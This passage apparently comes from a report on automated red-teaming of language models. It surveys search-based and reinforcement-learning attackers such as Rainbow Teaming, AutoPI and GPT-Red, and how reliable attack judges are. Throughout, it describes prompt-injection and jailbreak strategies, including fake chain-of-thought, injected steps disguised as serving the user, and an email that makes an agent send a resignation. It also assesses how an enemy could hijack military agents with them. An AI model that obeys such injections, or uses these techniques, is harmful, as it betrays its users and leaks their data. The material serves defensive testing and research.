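PAIR and TAP stop once an attack works, and they can find the same trick every time. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) describes a search that has to find different ones. It fills a grid of ten categories of harm, such as fraud, by ten styles of attack, such as role-play or misspelling. For each of the 100 cells, it looks for the one prompt of that category and style that draws the most unsafe reply.

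In each round, the program picks a prompt from the grid at random and chooses a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell's category and then its style. If the result is too similar to the original, the program discards it. Otherwise the target answers it, and a judge compares the answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produced. The more effective prompt is kept in the cell. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores because a prompt can reach the top of a fixed scale, after which no better prompt can score higher.

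The search runs for a set number of rounds instead of stopping when a prompt succeeds. After 2,000 rounds, about 92 per cent of the prompts in the grid worked on Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98 per cent on two weaker models. The search did worse when it wrote each prompt from scratch or when it rewrote prompts only within their own cells. So a trick that works for one kind of harm is often a good starting point for another.

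Zhou and colleagues got much poorer results from Rainbow Teaming on HarmBench, a benchmark of specified harmful requests, with success rates of 18 per cent on Llama-3.1-70B and zero on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is probably partly because Samvelyan and colleagues let the search choose any request within a category, including an easy one, while HarmBench fixes the request beforehand. This cannot fully explain the difference, because Rainbow Teaming beat PAIR when Samvelyan and colleagues tested it with 100 fixed requests. An enemy who wants drones to watch one particular quarry also has a fixed request, so the HarmBench figures are more relevant to hijacking.

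The grid has two limits. People choose its categories in advance, so the search cannot fill a cell nobody thought to include. The search also keeps only one prompt per cell, even when it finds several good ones. *RainbowPlus* (2025) removes the second limit by keeping every prompt that scores above a threshold.

Building these archives, like running PAIR, requires replies from the target, and an enemy could get replies only from a substitute model. A full grid is also more useful to a defender, who wants to find all the weaknesses, than to an enemy, who needs only one. An enemy might still want a few different attacks in reserve, so that analysts who catch the first forged report do not recognise the next.

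### Agents that add new methods

Zhou and colleagues' AutoRedTeamer extends its own attack library by reading research papers. One agent searches an academic database for jailbreak papers from the past year and scores each for novelty, difference from the attacks it already has, and reported results. It turns the promising ones into proposals, some of which combine ideas from several papers, and writes each proposal as a short program. It tries the program on a sample of HarmBench requests. If the attack succeeds on fewer than 30 per cent of them, the agent revises the code. Otherwise, it adds the attack to the library.

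A second agent runs the tests. For each request, it looks up similar past cases in a memory. The memory records how often each attack, and each combination of attacks, has worked and the resources it used. The agent picks an attack, applies it, reads the judge's verdict and can then combine it with another attack. A separate check replaces any prompt that no longer matches what the testers wanted to examine.

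The library began with four attacks by human researchers, including PAIR, and the first agent added eight from reading papers. On Llama-3.1-70B the system succeeded on 82 per cent of 240 requests, against 60 per cent for PAIR alone. Most of this gain came from choosing and combining attacks, since the system reached 75 per cent with only the original four. That accounts for about 15 points, and the new attacks added 7. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet the system reached 28 per cent, while no other search method exceeded 5 per cent. On GPT-4o an older system, AutoDAN-Turbo, did better, with 76 per cent against 69, after about 60,000 model calls of preparation.

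An enemy can read the same papers, and this stage needs no contact with the target. The trial runs and the memory need replies from it, however, so the enemy would again have to build them up on a copy. Results on one model may not apply to another, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the system could overfit to particular models.

### AutoPI, a worked case

AutoPI (Damianakis and Psounis, November 2026) applies several of these ideas to indirect prompt injection. It works through a catalogue of techniques, similar to how Rainbow Teaming works through a grid, and uses feedback to revise failed attacks, as PAIR does.

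The catalogue is a taxonomy called PIAtlas. It sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text, not by where the text appears or what it is for. Each of its six classes covers one thing the attacker can change: how strongly the text is framed as an instruction, who seems to have written it, how legible it is, the reason given for complying, the situation described, or the form of reply requested. The classes divide into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

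AutoPI takes in a scenario, which consists of a user's task and an attacker's goal. After each attempt it learns whether the goal was met, and it can read the agent's tool calls, their results and its visible replies. It cannot see the system prompt, the model's internals or any hidden reasoning. The search then has up to three stages:

1. It tries a seed, a ready-made injection such as the one that comes with the benchmark.
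2. It sweeps the taxonomy. A language model receives the definition of each sub-technique and writes one short line that uses it for this scenario.
3. It refines the failures. A judge reads what the agent did and gives a diagnosis, for instance that the agent treated the line as mere data or flagged it as out of place. The generator sees the diagnosis, the earlier failed versions and the surrounding document, and writes a new line with the same sub-technique.

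With three refinements for each of the 132 lines, the search makes at most 1 + 132 + 396 = 529 attempts, but by default it stops at the first success. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to summarise a web article and send the summary to Alice, and the attacker wants the agent to send Alice a phishing link. The seed failed, but the seventh attempt, a line that disguised its source, succeeded, so the search never reached the refinement stage.

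#### Refining one attack or trying them all

Damianakis and Psounis ran AutoPI on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark in which agents do banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, was the target, generator and judge. AgentDojo's own injection, used once and unchanged, broke 10.4 per cent of scenarios. They then compared two ways of using 529 attempts. Repeatedly refining that injection broke 67.0 per cent of scenarios, and the successful attacks used 20 of the 34 techniques. The full sweep with refinements broke 42.9 per cent but used 31 techniques.

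The reason seems to be that AgentDojo's seed is good. Of the attacks refined from it, 99 per cent kept at least one of its techniques, and no new technique appeared after 100 attempts. The sweep spent many attempts on methods that do not work on this model, but it kept finding ones that do. Damianakis and Psounis cite figures that show a similar trade-off in ASPIRE, another red-teaming system. A search that only refined broke 45.5 per cent of its tests and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that only explored broke 40.0 per cent and found 81.

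The advantage of refining depends on a strong seed. On IPI Arena, a benchmark of 41 scenarios, AgentDojo's unmodified injection broke none of them. Refining it broke 12 and the full sweep broke 14, which is too small a difference to prove much. Refining is the best choice for an enemy who already has an attack that nearly works, while the sweep is more useful to a defender who wants to train a model against many kinds of attack.

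#### Comparison with other attackers

The researchers also ran PIMiner, Climbing the Hill and AutoDojo on AgentDojo with the same target. They compared success using equal amounts of compute, including any used for training, except that AutoDojo used about three times as much. AutoDojo also does not support the office tasks, which are the hardest. The counts of techniques come from longer runs.

| Attacker | Trained or prepared beforehand | Scenarios broken, all tasks | Scenarios broken, without office tasks | Techniques, of 34 | GPU-seconds per attempt |
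|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, refining the seed | No | 68.2% | 86.9% | 20 | 0.6 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | No | 42.9% | 73.6% | 31 | 0.6 |
| Climbing the Hill | Yes | 84.1% | 96.9% | 21 | at least 4.7 |
| PIMiner | Yes | 57.3% | 81.7% | 22 | 14.5 |
| AutoDojo | No | not run | 62.2% | 21 | 2.9 |

AutoPI's 68.2 per cent comes from a slightly longer run of 601 attempts. AutoPI beat PIMiner even though PIMiner had collected its strategies on this benchmark and this model. Climbing the Hill was well ahead of both, so training an attacker is worthwhile if success is all that matters.

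AutoPI's lead in techniques is less impressive because the researchers counted techniques with the same taxonomy that AutoPI sweeps. To check for this, they compared samples of 98 successes, in which AutoPI's full sweep averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. On a measure of how much the texts differ, which does not use the taxonomy, AutoPI was level with PIMiner or behind it, depending on the software. AutoPI's lead was clearer in scenarios that AgentDojo's own injection could not break, where it averaged 26.0 techniques and PIMiner averaged 20.8.

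The full sweep took 305,400 agent runs, 23 hours and about 96 GPU-hours on five graphics processors. A shorter version without refinements took 29 GPU-hours and broke 24.4 per cent of scenarios. Either uses little enough compute to repeat whenever a new model arrives. However, an ordinary language model may refuse to write attacks. On IPI Arena, the generator produced no usable line in 24 per cent of the sweep's attempts because it declined some of the goals.

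#### What an enemy could use

Damianakis and Psounis call their threat model deliberately permissive and do not offer their figures as an estimate of real-world risk. An enemy outside a closed network would have to run AutoPI on a copy of the model with invented tasks. AutoPI writes each line for one known task, so the enemy would then have to pick out the lines that work for many tasks. The lines would suit a forged document well because they are short and therefore easier to hide. Those that succeeded in the sweep had a median length of 31 words, compared with 219 for Climbing the Hill.

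#### The result on Claude Haiku 5.5

Every attack did badly against Claude Haiku 5.5, a commercial model from Anthropic. AutoPI's full sweep broke 6 of the 97 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 529 attempts at each, and Climbing the Hill and PIMiner broke 5 each. AgentDojo's unchanged injection had already broken 4. Damianakis and Psounis describe AutoPI's success rate as 20 to 50 per cent higher than that of the other attacks, but the difference is only one or two scenarios and could easily be chance.

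In some 44,500 agent runs against Haiku 5.5, AutoPI broke only two more scenarios than a single fixed text did. On Qwen3.6-35B, the same method had raised the attack success rate from 10.4 to 42.9 per cent, so Haiku 5.5 is evidently much harder to inject, at least for this attacker. But a mid-sized open model wrote all of AutoPI's attacks, and the researchers did not try a stronger one, so a state with better models could break at least 6 scenarios.

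## Training a model to attack by reinforcement learning

AutoPI and the other search methods improve an attack but leave the attacker model unchanged, so a tester has to start again with each new scenario. In reinforcement learning, the attacker model writes many attacks, a judge scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's weights so that it writes more attacks like the ones that scored well. Training is expensive, but afterwards the model can often write a working attack on the first try. That would suit an enemy who has only a few tries at the target but has a similar model to train against.

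### The training loop

Training uses the usual test loop, but the judge's verdict becomes a reward. Given a scenario *z* (the user's task, the material the target will read and the attacker's goal), the attacker writes an attack *p* and earns a reward *r*, which in the simplest case is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The software then updates the attacker so as to raise its average reward

*J* = E[*r*(*z*, *p*)]

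where E stands for the average over all scenarios and all the attacks the model might write. With rewards of 0 and 1, *J* is the attack success rate per attempt.

A single reward is hard to learn from, because a poor attack may succeed in an easy scenario. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy. The attacker writes a group of *K* attacks for the same scenario, and the software gives each an "advantage"

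*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − *r̄*) / *σ*

where *r̄* is the average reward in the group and *σ* its standard deviation. Attacks with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. If one attack in a group of eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6, and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker has no success to learn from.

### Why success alone produces one trick

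Suppose an attacker is rewarded only for success, and one trick works 95 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent. Always using the first gives an average reward of 0.95, and any mixture of the two gives less, so the best policy is to repeat the first trick every time. The attacker also tends to start repeating one trick early in training, because each success makes it more likely to use that trick again, and soon it hardly tries anything else.

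Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this at OpenAI by having the attacker write several attacks in a row and rewarding it for changing its approach. The core of their reward is

*R* = *S* × *D*, with *D* = 1 − maxₜ sim(*p*, *pₜ*)

where *S* is the judge's score for success and sim(*p*, *pₜ*) is the similarity between the new attack and an earlier one in the sequence. Only the most similar earlier attack counts. Repeating the first trick word for word now earns 0.95 × 0 = 0. If the second trick has a similarity of 0.4 to the first, it earns 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.48. Multiplying the terms stops the attacker from ignoring one of them, as it could if they were added.

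The full reward has two more factors. One keeps the first attack close to an example of its goal, and the other penalises length, because the attackers had learned to look more varied by adding arbitrary text. Beutel and colleagues also had to avoid rewarding the attacker for variety that came only from its goals. They turned each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, removed the part that reflected the goal, and compared what was left, which is mostly style.

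They tested this on jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo. In these results, a diversity of zero means that all the attacks are alike.

| Attacker | Success per attempt | Overall diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Full reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The attacker rewarded only for success ended up with almost no variety in its attacks. A tester could easily miss this, because both trained attackers had a success rate of 100 per cent when Beutel and colleagues counted only the best attack in each sequence of ten.

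The 79 per cent also needs careful interpretation, because half of *S* in these jailbreak tests came from a general filter for offensive content and half from a check on the specific goal. The attackers mostly learned to set off the filter, and those with a diversity reward met their specific goal in only 3 per cent of attempts. For indirect prompt injection, where only the specific goal counted, the full method succeeded in 35 per cent of attempts, up from 2 per cent before training. Those goals were mild, such as getting the model to add a link or answer in a certain style.

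### Getting the first success

The next attack models were trained to carry out prompt injection against better defended targets. RL-Hammer, introduced in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), succeeded in 98 per cent of cases against GPT-4o and 72 per cent against GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to rank a developer's instructions above text from other sources. Early in training against a strong model, almost every attack fails, so the attacker has little to learn from. *PISmith* (2026) explains that RL-Hammer eases this problem by training on several targets at once, including easy ones. *Learning to Inject*, by Chen, Zhang and Tramer, instead replaces the success-or-failure reward with one based on comparing attacks.

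OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model trained to attack Atlas, a browser in which ChatGPT can read pages, click and type for the user. While it was still reasoning, the attacker could send a draft attack to a simulator, which ran the browser agent on the draft and returned the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker could use these to find where a failed attempt went wrong. OpenAI does not show outsiders this reasoning, so an enemy attacking the same agent would have less to learn from.

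The Atlas attacker found strategies that had not come up in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, it planted an email in the inbox of a user who later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. OpenAI's announcement includes no success rates, so the attacker is hard to compare with RL-Hammer.

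By 2026 the best models had become so resistant that a new attacker might never succeed at all. Yin and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. If *s* is the chance that one attack on a scenario succeeds, the share of groups with both a success and a failure is

*Λ* = E[1 − (1 − *s*)ᴷ − *s*ᴷ]

If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds and the attacker learns from groups of eight attempts, fewer than one group in a thousand would contain a success to learn from. One solution is a curriculum, in which a single attacker trains against a series of targets, each harder than the last, and moves to a new target only if it already sometimes succeeds against that target.

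The attacker was a small open model with 4 billion parameters. The final targets were Luna and Terra, the two smaller models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. The tests used AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection scenarios, and allowed ten attempts at each.

| Training targets, in order | Tested on | Success per attempt | Scenarios broken within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna | 0% | 0% |
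| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

After training on GPT-5-nano alone, the attacker failed in all 1,800 attempts on Terra. After further training on Luna, it succeeded in 1.9 per cent of attempts on Terra, and even this low rate was enough for it to start learning from.

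The attacks also changed in character. In the published example, the attacker from GPT-4o-mini announced in capital letters that the user's task was cancelled. Later attackers kept the user's task and presented their own goal as a necessary first step, so that obeying seemed to serve the user. This may be why the final attacker also worked on models it had not been trained against. On six such models, including one specially trained to resist injection, it succeeded in between 21.8 and 95.4 per cent of scenarios within ten attempts. An enemy could therefore train an attacker on commercial models and then use it against a closed system. But Yin and colleagues' attacker sees the user's request before it writes the attack, and an enemy who plants a document usually cannot.

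### Attackers that take a goal in plain words

An army testing an AI agent would want to choose the goals of the attacks, such as getting the agent to send drones to an empty quarry, without building a new attacker for each goal. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at NVIDIA to build such an attacker. A large language model receives a goal in plain words and writes specific examples of it, ways of disguising the request, and a rubric for judging success. A smaller model then learns to write attacks from the examples and disguises. It receives a reward of 1 for an attack that works, 0 for one that fails, and −0.2 for a reply too badly formatted to contain a usable attack.

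The researchers trained the attacker on 15 goals, mostly kinds of offensive language, and tested it on six others that all involved code or control characters. On the training goals, the best version succeeded in 85 per cent of attempts, up from 34 per cent before training. On the new goals, its success rate rose only from 21 to 29 per cent, although a version trained on a different target reached 38 per cent. Some of the difference may come from how success was measured, since a language model judged the attempts on the training goals and garak's detectors judged those on the new ones. For some of the new goals, the success rate was zero because the large model had changed the goal while writing its examples. Even so, much of what the attacker learned from the training goals evidently did not help it with the new ones.

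Padmakumar and colleagues also added a diversity term. In some runs it improved variety and success on new goals. But it made training less stable, and other runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

### GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is the company's strongest automated attacker. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPT-Red* how they trained it from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. They used self-play, in which the attacker and the models it attacks, called defenders, learn at the same time. The training took roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model, and the researchers call it the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI has kept GPT-Red internal.

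#### What the attacker controls

Most of the scenarios started as ordinary training tasks for OpenAI's models. The researchers interrupt a task at one point and let GPT-Red write text there.

| Scenario | What GPT-Red can write |
|---|---|
| Chat under fixed instructions | One message that ranks below the instructions |
| Web browsing | The text of one website |
| Email and calendar | One email body or calendar description |
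| Other tools | The output of one tool |
| Coding | Selected local files, or one tool's output |
| Operating a computer from screenshots | An image in one part of a web page, such as a banner advertisement |
| Searching the web or documents | An image added to the results or replacing one of them |
| Jailbreaks | The user's messages, over one or more turns |

If GPT-Red replaces an image, the user's question must still be answerable from the new image. The attack goals in the injection scenarios include stealing simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting a directory.

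This is fairly close to the position of an enemy who forges one document in a batch, but GPT-Red has much more information. It usually gets the user's latest message and the original text at the place where it will write, and it can make a limited number of queries to the defender. It often gets the defender's token probabilities too, and sometimes a record of everything the defender did in response. An enemy could get much of this by rehearsing on a downloaded copy of the defender, but not the user's message.

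#### Self-play and the rewards

A round of self-play goes as follows:

1. The training software picks a scenario, a defender, a place for the attack and a goal.
2. GPT-Red drafts attacks and tries them on the defender. It keeps each draft in a file, so it can change a few words and test again, or write a program that tests many versions at once.
3. It submits a final attack, and the software discards the trial runs.
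4. Programs and language models check that the attack stays within the rules, for instance on length and format. An invalid attack earns 0.
5. The defender resumes its task with the attack in place.
6. The software calculates the rewards and updates both models.

In an injection scenario, the defender has to ignore the attack and complete the user's task, so it cannot do well by refusing everything. GPT-Red is rewarded if a valid attack achieves the goal, so if the goal was to steal a file, an attack that only makes the defender fail at its task earns no reward. GPT-Red is therefore trained more to hijack the defender than to confuse it, although in the chat scenarios its goal may be to make the defender break any of its instructions.

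A rubric scores jailbreaks on a sliding scale instead, based on how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. GPT-Red tries to raise this score, and the defender tries to lower it. The software rejects prompts that already contain the harmful material and ask only for a translation or a similar task.

In a smaller controlled run, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a strategy and fell as the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker then moved on to another. Later versions of the attacker were nearly always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, so the attacker had not simply forgotten its old skills while learning new ones. Defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust than those trained against a fixed one.

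#### Collapse with a single defender

Wallace and colleagues first tried self-play with only one defender, and the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. When they kept the defender fixed and trained only the attacker, the attacker became good against that defender but worse against others, and it was also more likely to collapse. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had similarly argued in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* that attackers and defenders trained separately overfit to each other's flaws.

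To keep the attacker from relying on a single trick, Wallace and colleagues trained it against many defenders, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack. No one trick works best against all of them, so the attacker does better if it first finds out what its current defender is weak against. Beutel and colleagues had rewarded the attacker for variety, whereas Wallace and colleagues describe no such reward and rely on the variety of defenders. To check the effect, they trained an early version against nine fixed defenders and replayed the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. The attacks did not always work there, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each defender. It is less clear how varied the final GPT-Red's attacks are, because the evidence is mostly the researchers' own reading of them.

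#### Fake reasoning

An early version of GPT-Red found a new class of attack, which OpenAI calls "fake chain-of-thought". The attack imitates a chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. In one example, GPT-Red wrote a search result with plausible content followed by what looked like the defender's own notes, in which it cited a nonexistent company policy and concluded that it should run a certain command. The defender went on as though it had reached that conclusion itself, and sent simulated user data to the attacker. As with other injections, the model could not reliably tell the planted text from its own.

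Such attacks appeared only late in training, after simpler ones such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Researchers outside OpenAI found the same weakness at about the same time. In the chat setting, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 per cent of a set of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 per cent.

GPT-Red can also attack successfully outside the scenarios it was trained on. On ten new data-theft tasks against a coding agent, it did about as well on the easy tasks as a GPT-5.5 that had the same tools but no attack training, and better on the harder ones, where GPT-5.5 stalled. It also did better than human attackers in a replica of a public competition, and it manipulated a live vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office. It is probably weaker at image-based attacks, jailbreaks and attacks over several turns, because it has had less training on them.

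### Hardening GPT-5.6

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to produce attacks for adversarial training, and earlier versions had supplied attacks for several models before GPT-5.6. For some tests, Wallace and colleagues ranked the attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and held back the stronger half. They also held back whole sets of tasks, including all the coding tasks. By the end of training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89 per cent in the best case.

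OpenAI publicised a far more impressive figure. According to its web page *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the family, fails on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, or one in 2,000. In a direct injection, the attacker writes as the user and tries to override the developer's instructions. OpenAI kept the test scenarios out of training. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines the rate as the number of successful attacks divided by the total number of queries to the defender. This is a rate per attempt, so the share of scenarios that GPT-Red eventually broke could be much higher.

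Indirect injections, which are closer to what an enemy would do with a forged document, worked more often than direct attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports success rates of 3.77 per cent for Sol, 3.32 for Terra and 2.94 for Luna. Sol's rate is about 75 times its rate for direct attacks.

#### Whether the model simply refuses more

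A model can resist hijacking by refusing most requests, but then it is not much use. OpenAI says it checked for this with general capability tests and tasks designed to catch needless refusals, and found normal capabilities unaffected, but it gives no numbers. There is some reason to believe the claim, because the defenders' reward depended on finishing the user's task. Yin and colleagues also provide some outside evidence. When they attacked Sol, it still completed 75.0 per cent of the users' tasks, which a model that refused by default could not have done. They do not say how many it completes without an attack, so the effect of the added resistance on its usefulness is unknown.

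#### Resistance to a new attacker

GPT-5.6 was trained on attacks written by GPT-Red. Tests in new scenarios show that what it learned carries over to other tasks, but GPT-Red wrote the attacks in those tests too. A model could learn to recognise patterns in GPT-Red's attacks and still be vulnerable to other kinds, so a low success rate for a new attacker would be stronger evidence of robustness.

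The attacker from Yin and colleagues is new in this sense, and it can be compared with GPT-Red on all three models. Both columns show the success rate per attempt for indirect injections.

| Target | GPT-Red | Yin and colleagues | Did their attacker train on this target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 2.94% | 69.6% | Yes |
| Terra | 3.32% | 18.3% | Yes |
| Sol | 3.77% | 2.9% | No |

The new attacker succeeded against Luna more than 20 times as often as GPT-Red, although it is a far smaller model. Luna had been the most resistant model to GPT-Red but was the least resistant to the new attacker. The two tests used different scenarios, so the ratios are only rough. OpenAI also tests its models at high reasoning effort, while the new attacker's figures are for medium effort. This difference probably matters little, since raising Terra's reasoning effort reduced the attacker's success only to 17.6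 per cent.

The attacker broke only 7.3 per cent of scenarios on Sol within ten attempts, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because Yin and colleagues could not afford to train the attacker against Sol. On Terra, it broke 6.1 per cent of scenarios before training against Terra and 45.0 per cent afterwards.

A new attacker can also mislead testers if it never starts to learn. RL-Hammer and PISmith, the reinforcement-learning method that Yin and colleagues used at each stage, both scored zero when they trained on Luna without a curriculum. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that Luna was immune. In *AutoDojo* (2026), both methods did better against nearly every defence with their full training budgets, but AutoDojo's own search still beat them against eight defences. A careful test would therefore use a search method as well as a trained attacker.

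The attacker also has to train against the model being tested. *Heads of Security* (2026) prints attacks from two RL-Hammer attackers trained against different hardened models. One wrote long, repetitive demands, while the other wrote shorter texts claiming that the agent already had permission. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains a separate attacker against each model it compares, then tests each attacker on 100 cases held out of training. An army that had trained a model further could likewise train an attacker against its own version.

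## Deciding whether an attack worked and counting successes

Search programs keep the attacks that a judge scores highly, and attackers trained by reinforcement learning learn whatever the judge rewards. A judge's mistakes therefore affect the attacks as well as the final score. An attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret until the tester knows how often the judge is wrong, and in which direction.

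### Programs and model judges

Damianakis and Psounis explain that when the target is an agent, the judge can often be an ordinary program, usually one that reads the agent's tool calls or the final state of the simulated environment. A program takes little compute and gives the same verdict every time, but it detects only what someone wrote a rule for.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, compared how well programs and model judges caught errors by agents that work with patients' health records. The study used 416 faulty copies of 193 correct runs, each copy with one planted error, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory test. Nobody was attacking the agents, but as in judging an attack, the task was largely to tell from a record whether an agent had done something wrong. The benchmark's own program caught 91 per cent of the errors but passed all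 38 runs with a skipped test. A second program had a rule for skipped tests and caught all 38, but it missed every order that used the wrong code for a drug, test or referral. It caught 71 per cent of errors overall, and a majority vote of six model judges caught 87 per cent. Together, the second program and the vote caught 97 per cent.

The model judges needed to see what the agent had done. When given only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 56 per cent of the correct runs and could not tell faulty runs from correct ones. With the agent's tool calls as well, they still flagged about 40 per cent, but this fell to 7 per cent when they were also given the health records that the agent had received. Adding the agent's written reasoning brought no overall improvement and made the judges worse at detecting values the agent had misreported.

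For jailbreaks, the judge usually has only a reply to read. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges on 596 replies that people had already labelled. One was a classifier trained for this job, and the others were small general-purpose models given short instructions. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures.

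| Judge | Precision | Recall | ASR on the same replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of human labellers | – | – | 45% |
| Trained classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

A tester could therefore report almost any success rate between 3 and 53 per cent for the same replies by changing the judge. Gao did not tune the wording of the judges' instructions or test any leading commercial model, so larger models with better instructions would probably judge more accurately. Gao also found that harmless wording around a reply could change a judge's verdict.

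Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected 6,642 human labels for replies that four models gave under attack. They then tested four published specialised judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. However, the researchers had labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, because most attacks fail and paying people to read obvious refusals is wasteful. The result therefore applies to replies that look harmful at first sight, and the judges would do better on a full set of replies. Using more judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

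Model judges do much better when the question is narrow. In *PISmith*, where the injected task might be to tell users that their access was suspended, two people agreed with the model judge on 196 of 200 results. In all four disagreements, the judge had counted a partial or ambiguous result as a success. *VPI-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of injections that reach agents through what they see on screen, checked its judges against 100 hand-labelled logs. The judges' majority vote was right 98 per cent of the time about whether the agent had attempted a task and 95 per cent of the time about whether it had completed it.

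Judging whether an agent finished a long job is harder. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five model judges on runs in which the agent either had succeeded or only appeared to have. The score was the probability that a judge would correctly rank a random pair of runs, one of each kind, so guessing would score 0.5. No setup scored above 0.65, even when the judge received the full task specification. The judges tended to treat a long series of actions as evidence of completion, whether or not the actions had changed anything. A program that checked the system's final state would not make that mistake.

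### False positives when successes are rare

Successful attacks on the best models are now rare, so even a fairly good judge gives misleading results. Suppose 0.5 per cent of 100,000 attacks truly succeed, and the judge catches 90 per cent of the successes but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the failures. It catches 450 of the 500 successes and also flags 1,990 of the 99,500 failures. It therefore reports an ASR of 2.4 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent, and about four in five of its 2,440 reported successes are false. Ghafouri's best judge had the same problem. Only 25 per cent of its warnings would be correct if one run in 100 contained an error, and 63 per cent if one in 20 did.

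Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general relationship. If *q* is the true success rate, *h* the share of successes that the judge catches and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly flags, the expected ASR is

*R* = *hq* + *f*(1 − *q*)

A tester who knows *h* and *f* can solve this for the true rate:

*q* = (*R* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

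In the example, this gives (2.44 − 2) / (90 − 2), or 0.5 per cent. But when successes are rare, a small error in *f* changes the result a lot. If *f* were really 1.5 per cent, the same ASR would give a true rate of 1.1 per cent, and if *f* were 2.4 per cent, the true rate would be less than 0.05 per cent. Measuring *f* to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 failed attacks labelled by hand. Having people read the 2,440 flagged attacks would be simpler and would remove the false successes, but it would not recover the 50 successes that the judge missed.

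The formula also limits how often a judge can have wrongly flagged failures as successes, because *R* cannot be much lower than *f*. OpenAI's figure of 0.05 per cent for GPT-Red's direct injections means that the judge wrongly flagged at most about one failure in 2,000. The figure does not show how many real successes the judge missed.

### Hijacks, confusion and the right answer

A program can easily score hijacks, because it only has to look for the attacker's chosen action in the log. Some hijacks also involve free text, such as an email that must contain a certain false claim. For these, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, use code to extract the relevant field and then ask a model judge one yes-or-no question about that field alone. People agreed with the automatic scores in 97.2 per cent of the judgments they checked.

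Zhang and colleagues at Amazon studied attacks that spoil the user's task rather than replace it. In one case, an agent settles a dispute over a damaged item. The refund is $1,074.99 according to the buyer's evidence, but $899.99 according to the order record. The user tells the agent to go by the order record, so a program can check the result by comparing two numbers. The researchers required every case to have a source that decides the answer, but two people who independently reviewed the 111 draft cases agreed only 84.7 per cent of the time on whether a case met this requirement, less often than on the other two requirements. The researchers revised or dropped the doubtful cases and kept 90.

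Many military tasks have no equivalent of an order record. A captured document may be the only source on the enemy unit that wrote it. Zhang and colleagues treat a false statement as misinformation, not injection, when it comes from a source with the authority to settle the matter, and they note that detecting it usually requires independent evidence. If a forged supply report gives a false fuel figure, a summary that repeats the figure may still be a good summary of the report. The tester has to decide whether the agent should have repeated the figure, repeated it with a warning, or left it out.

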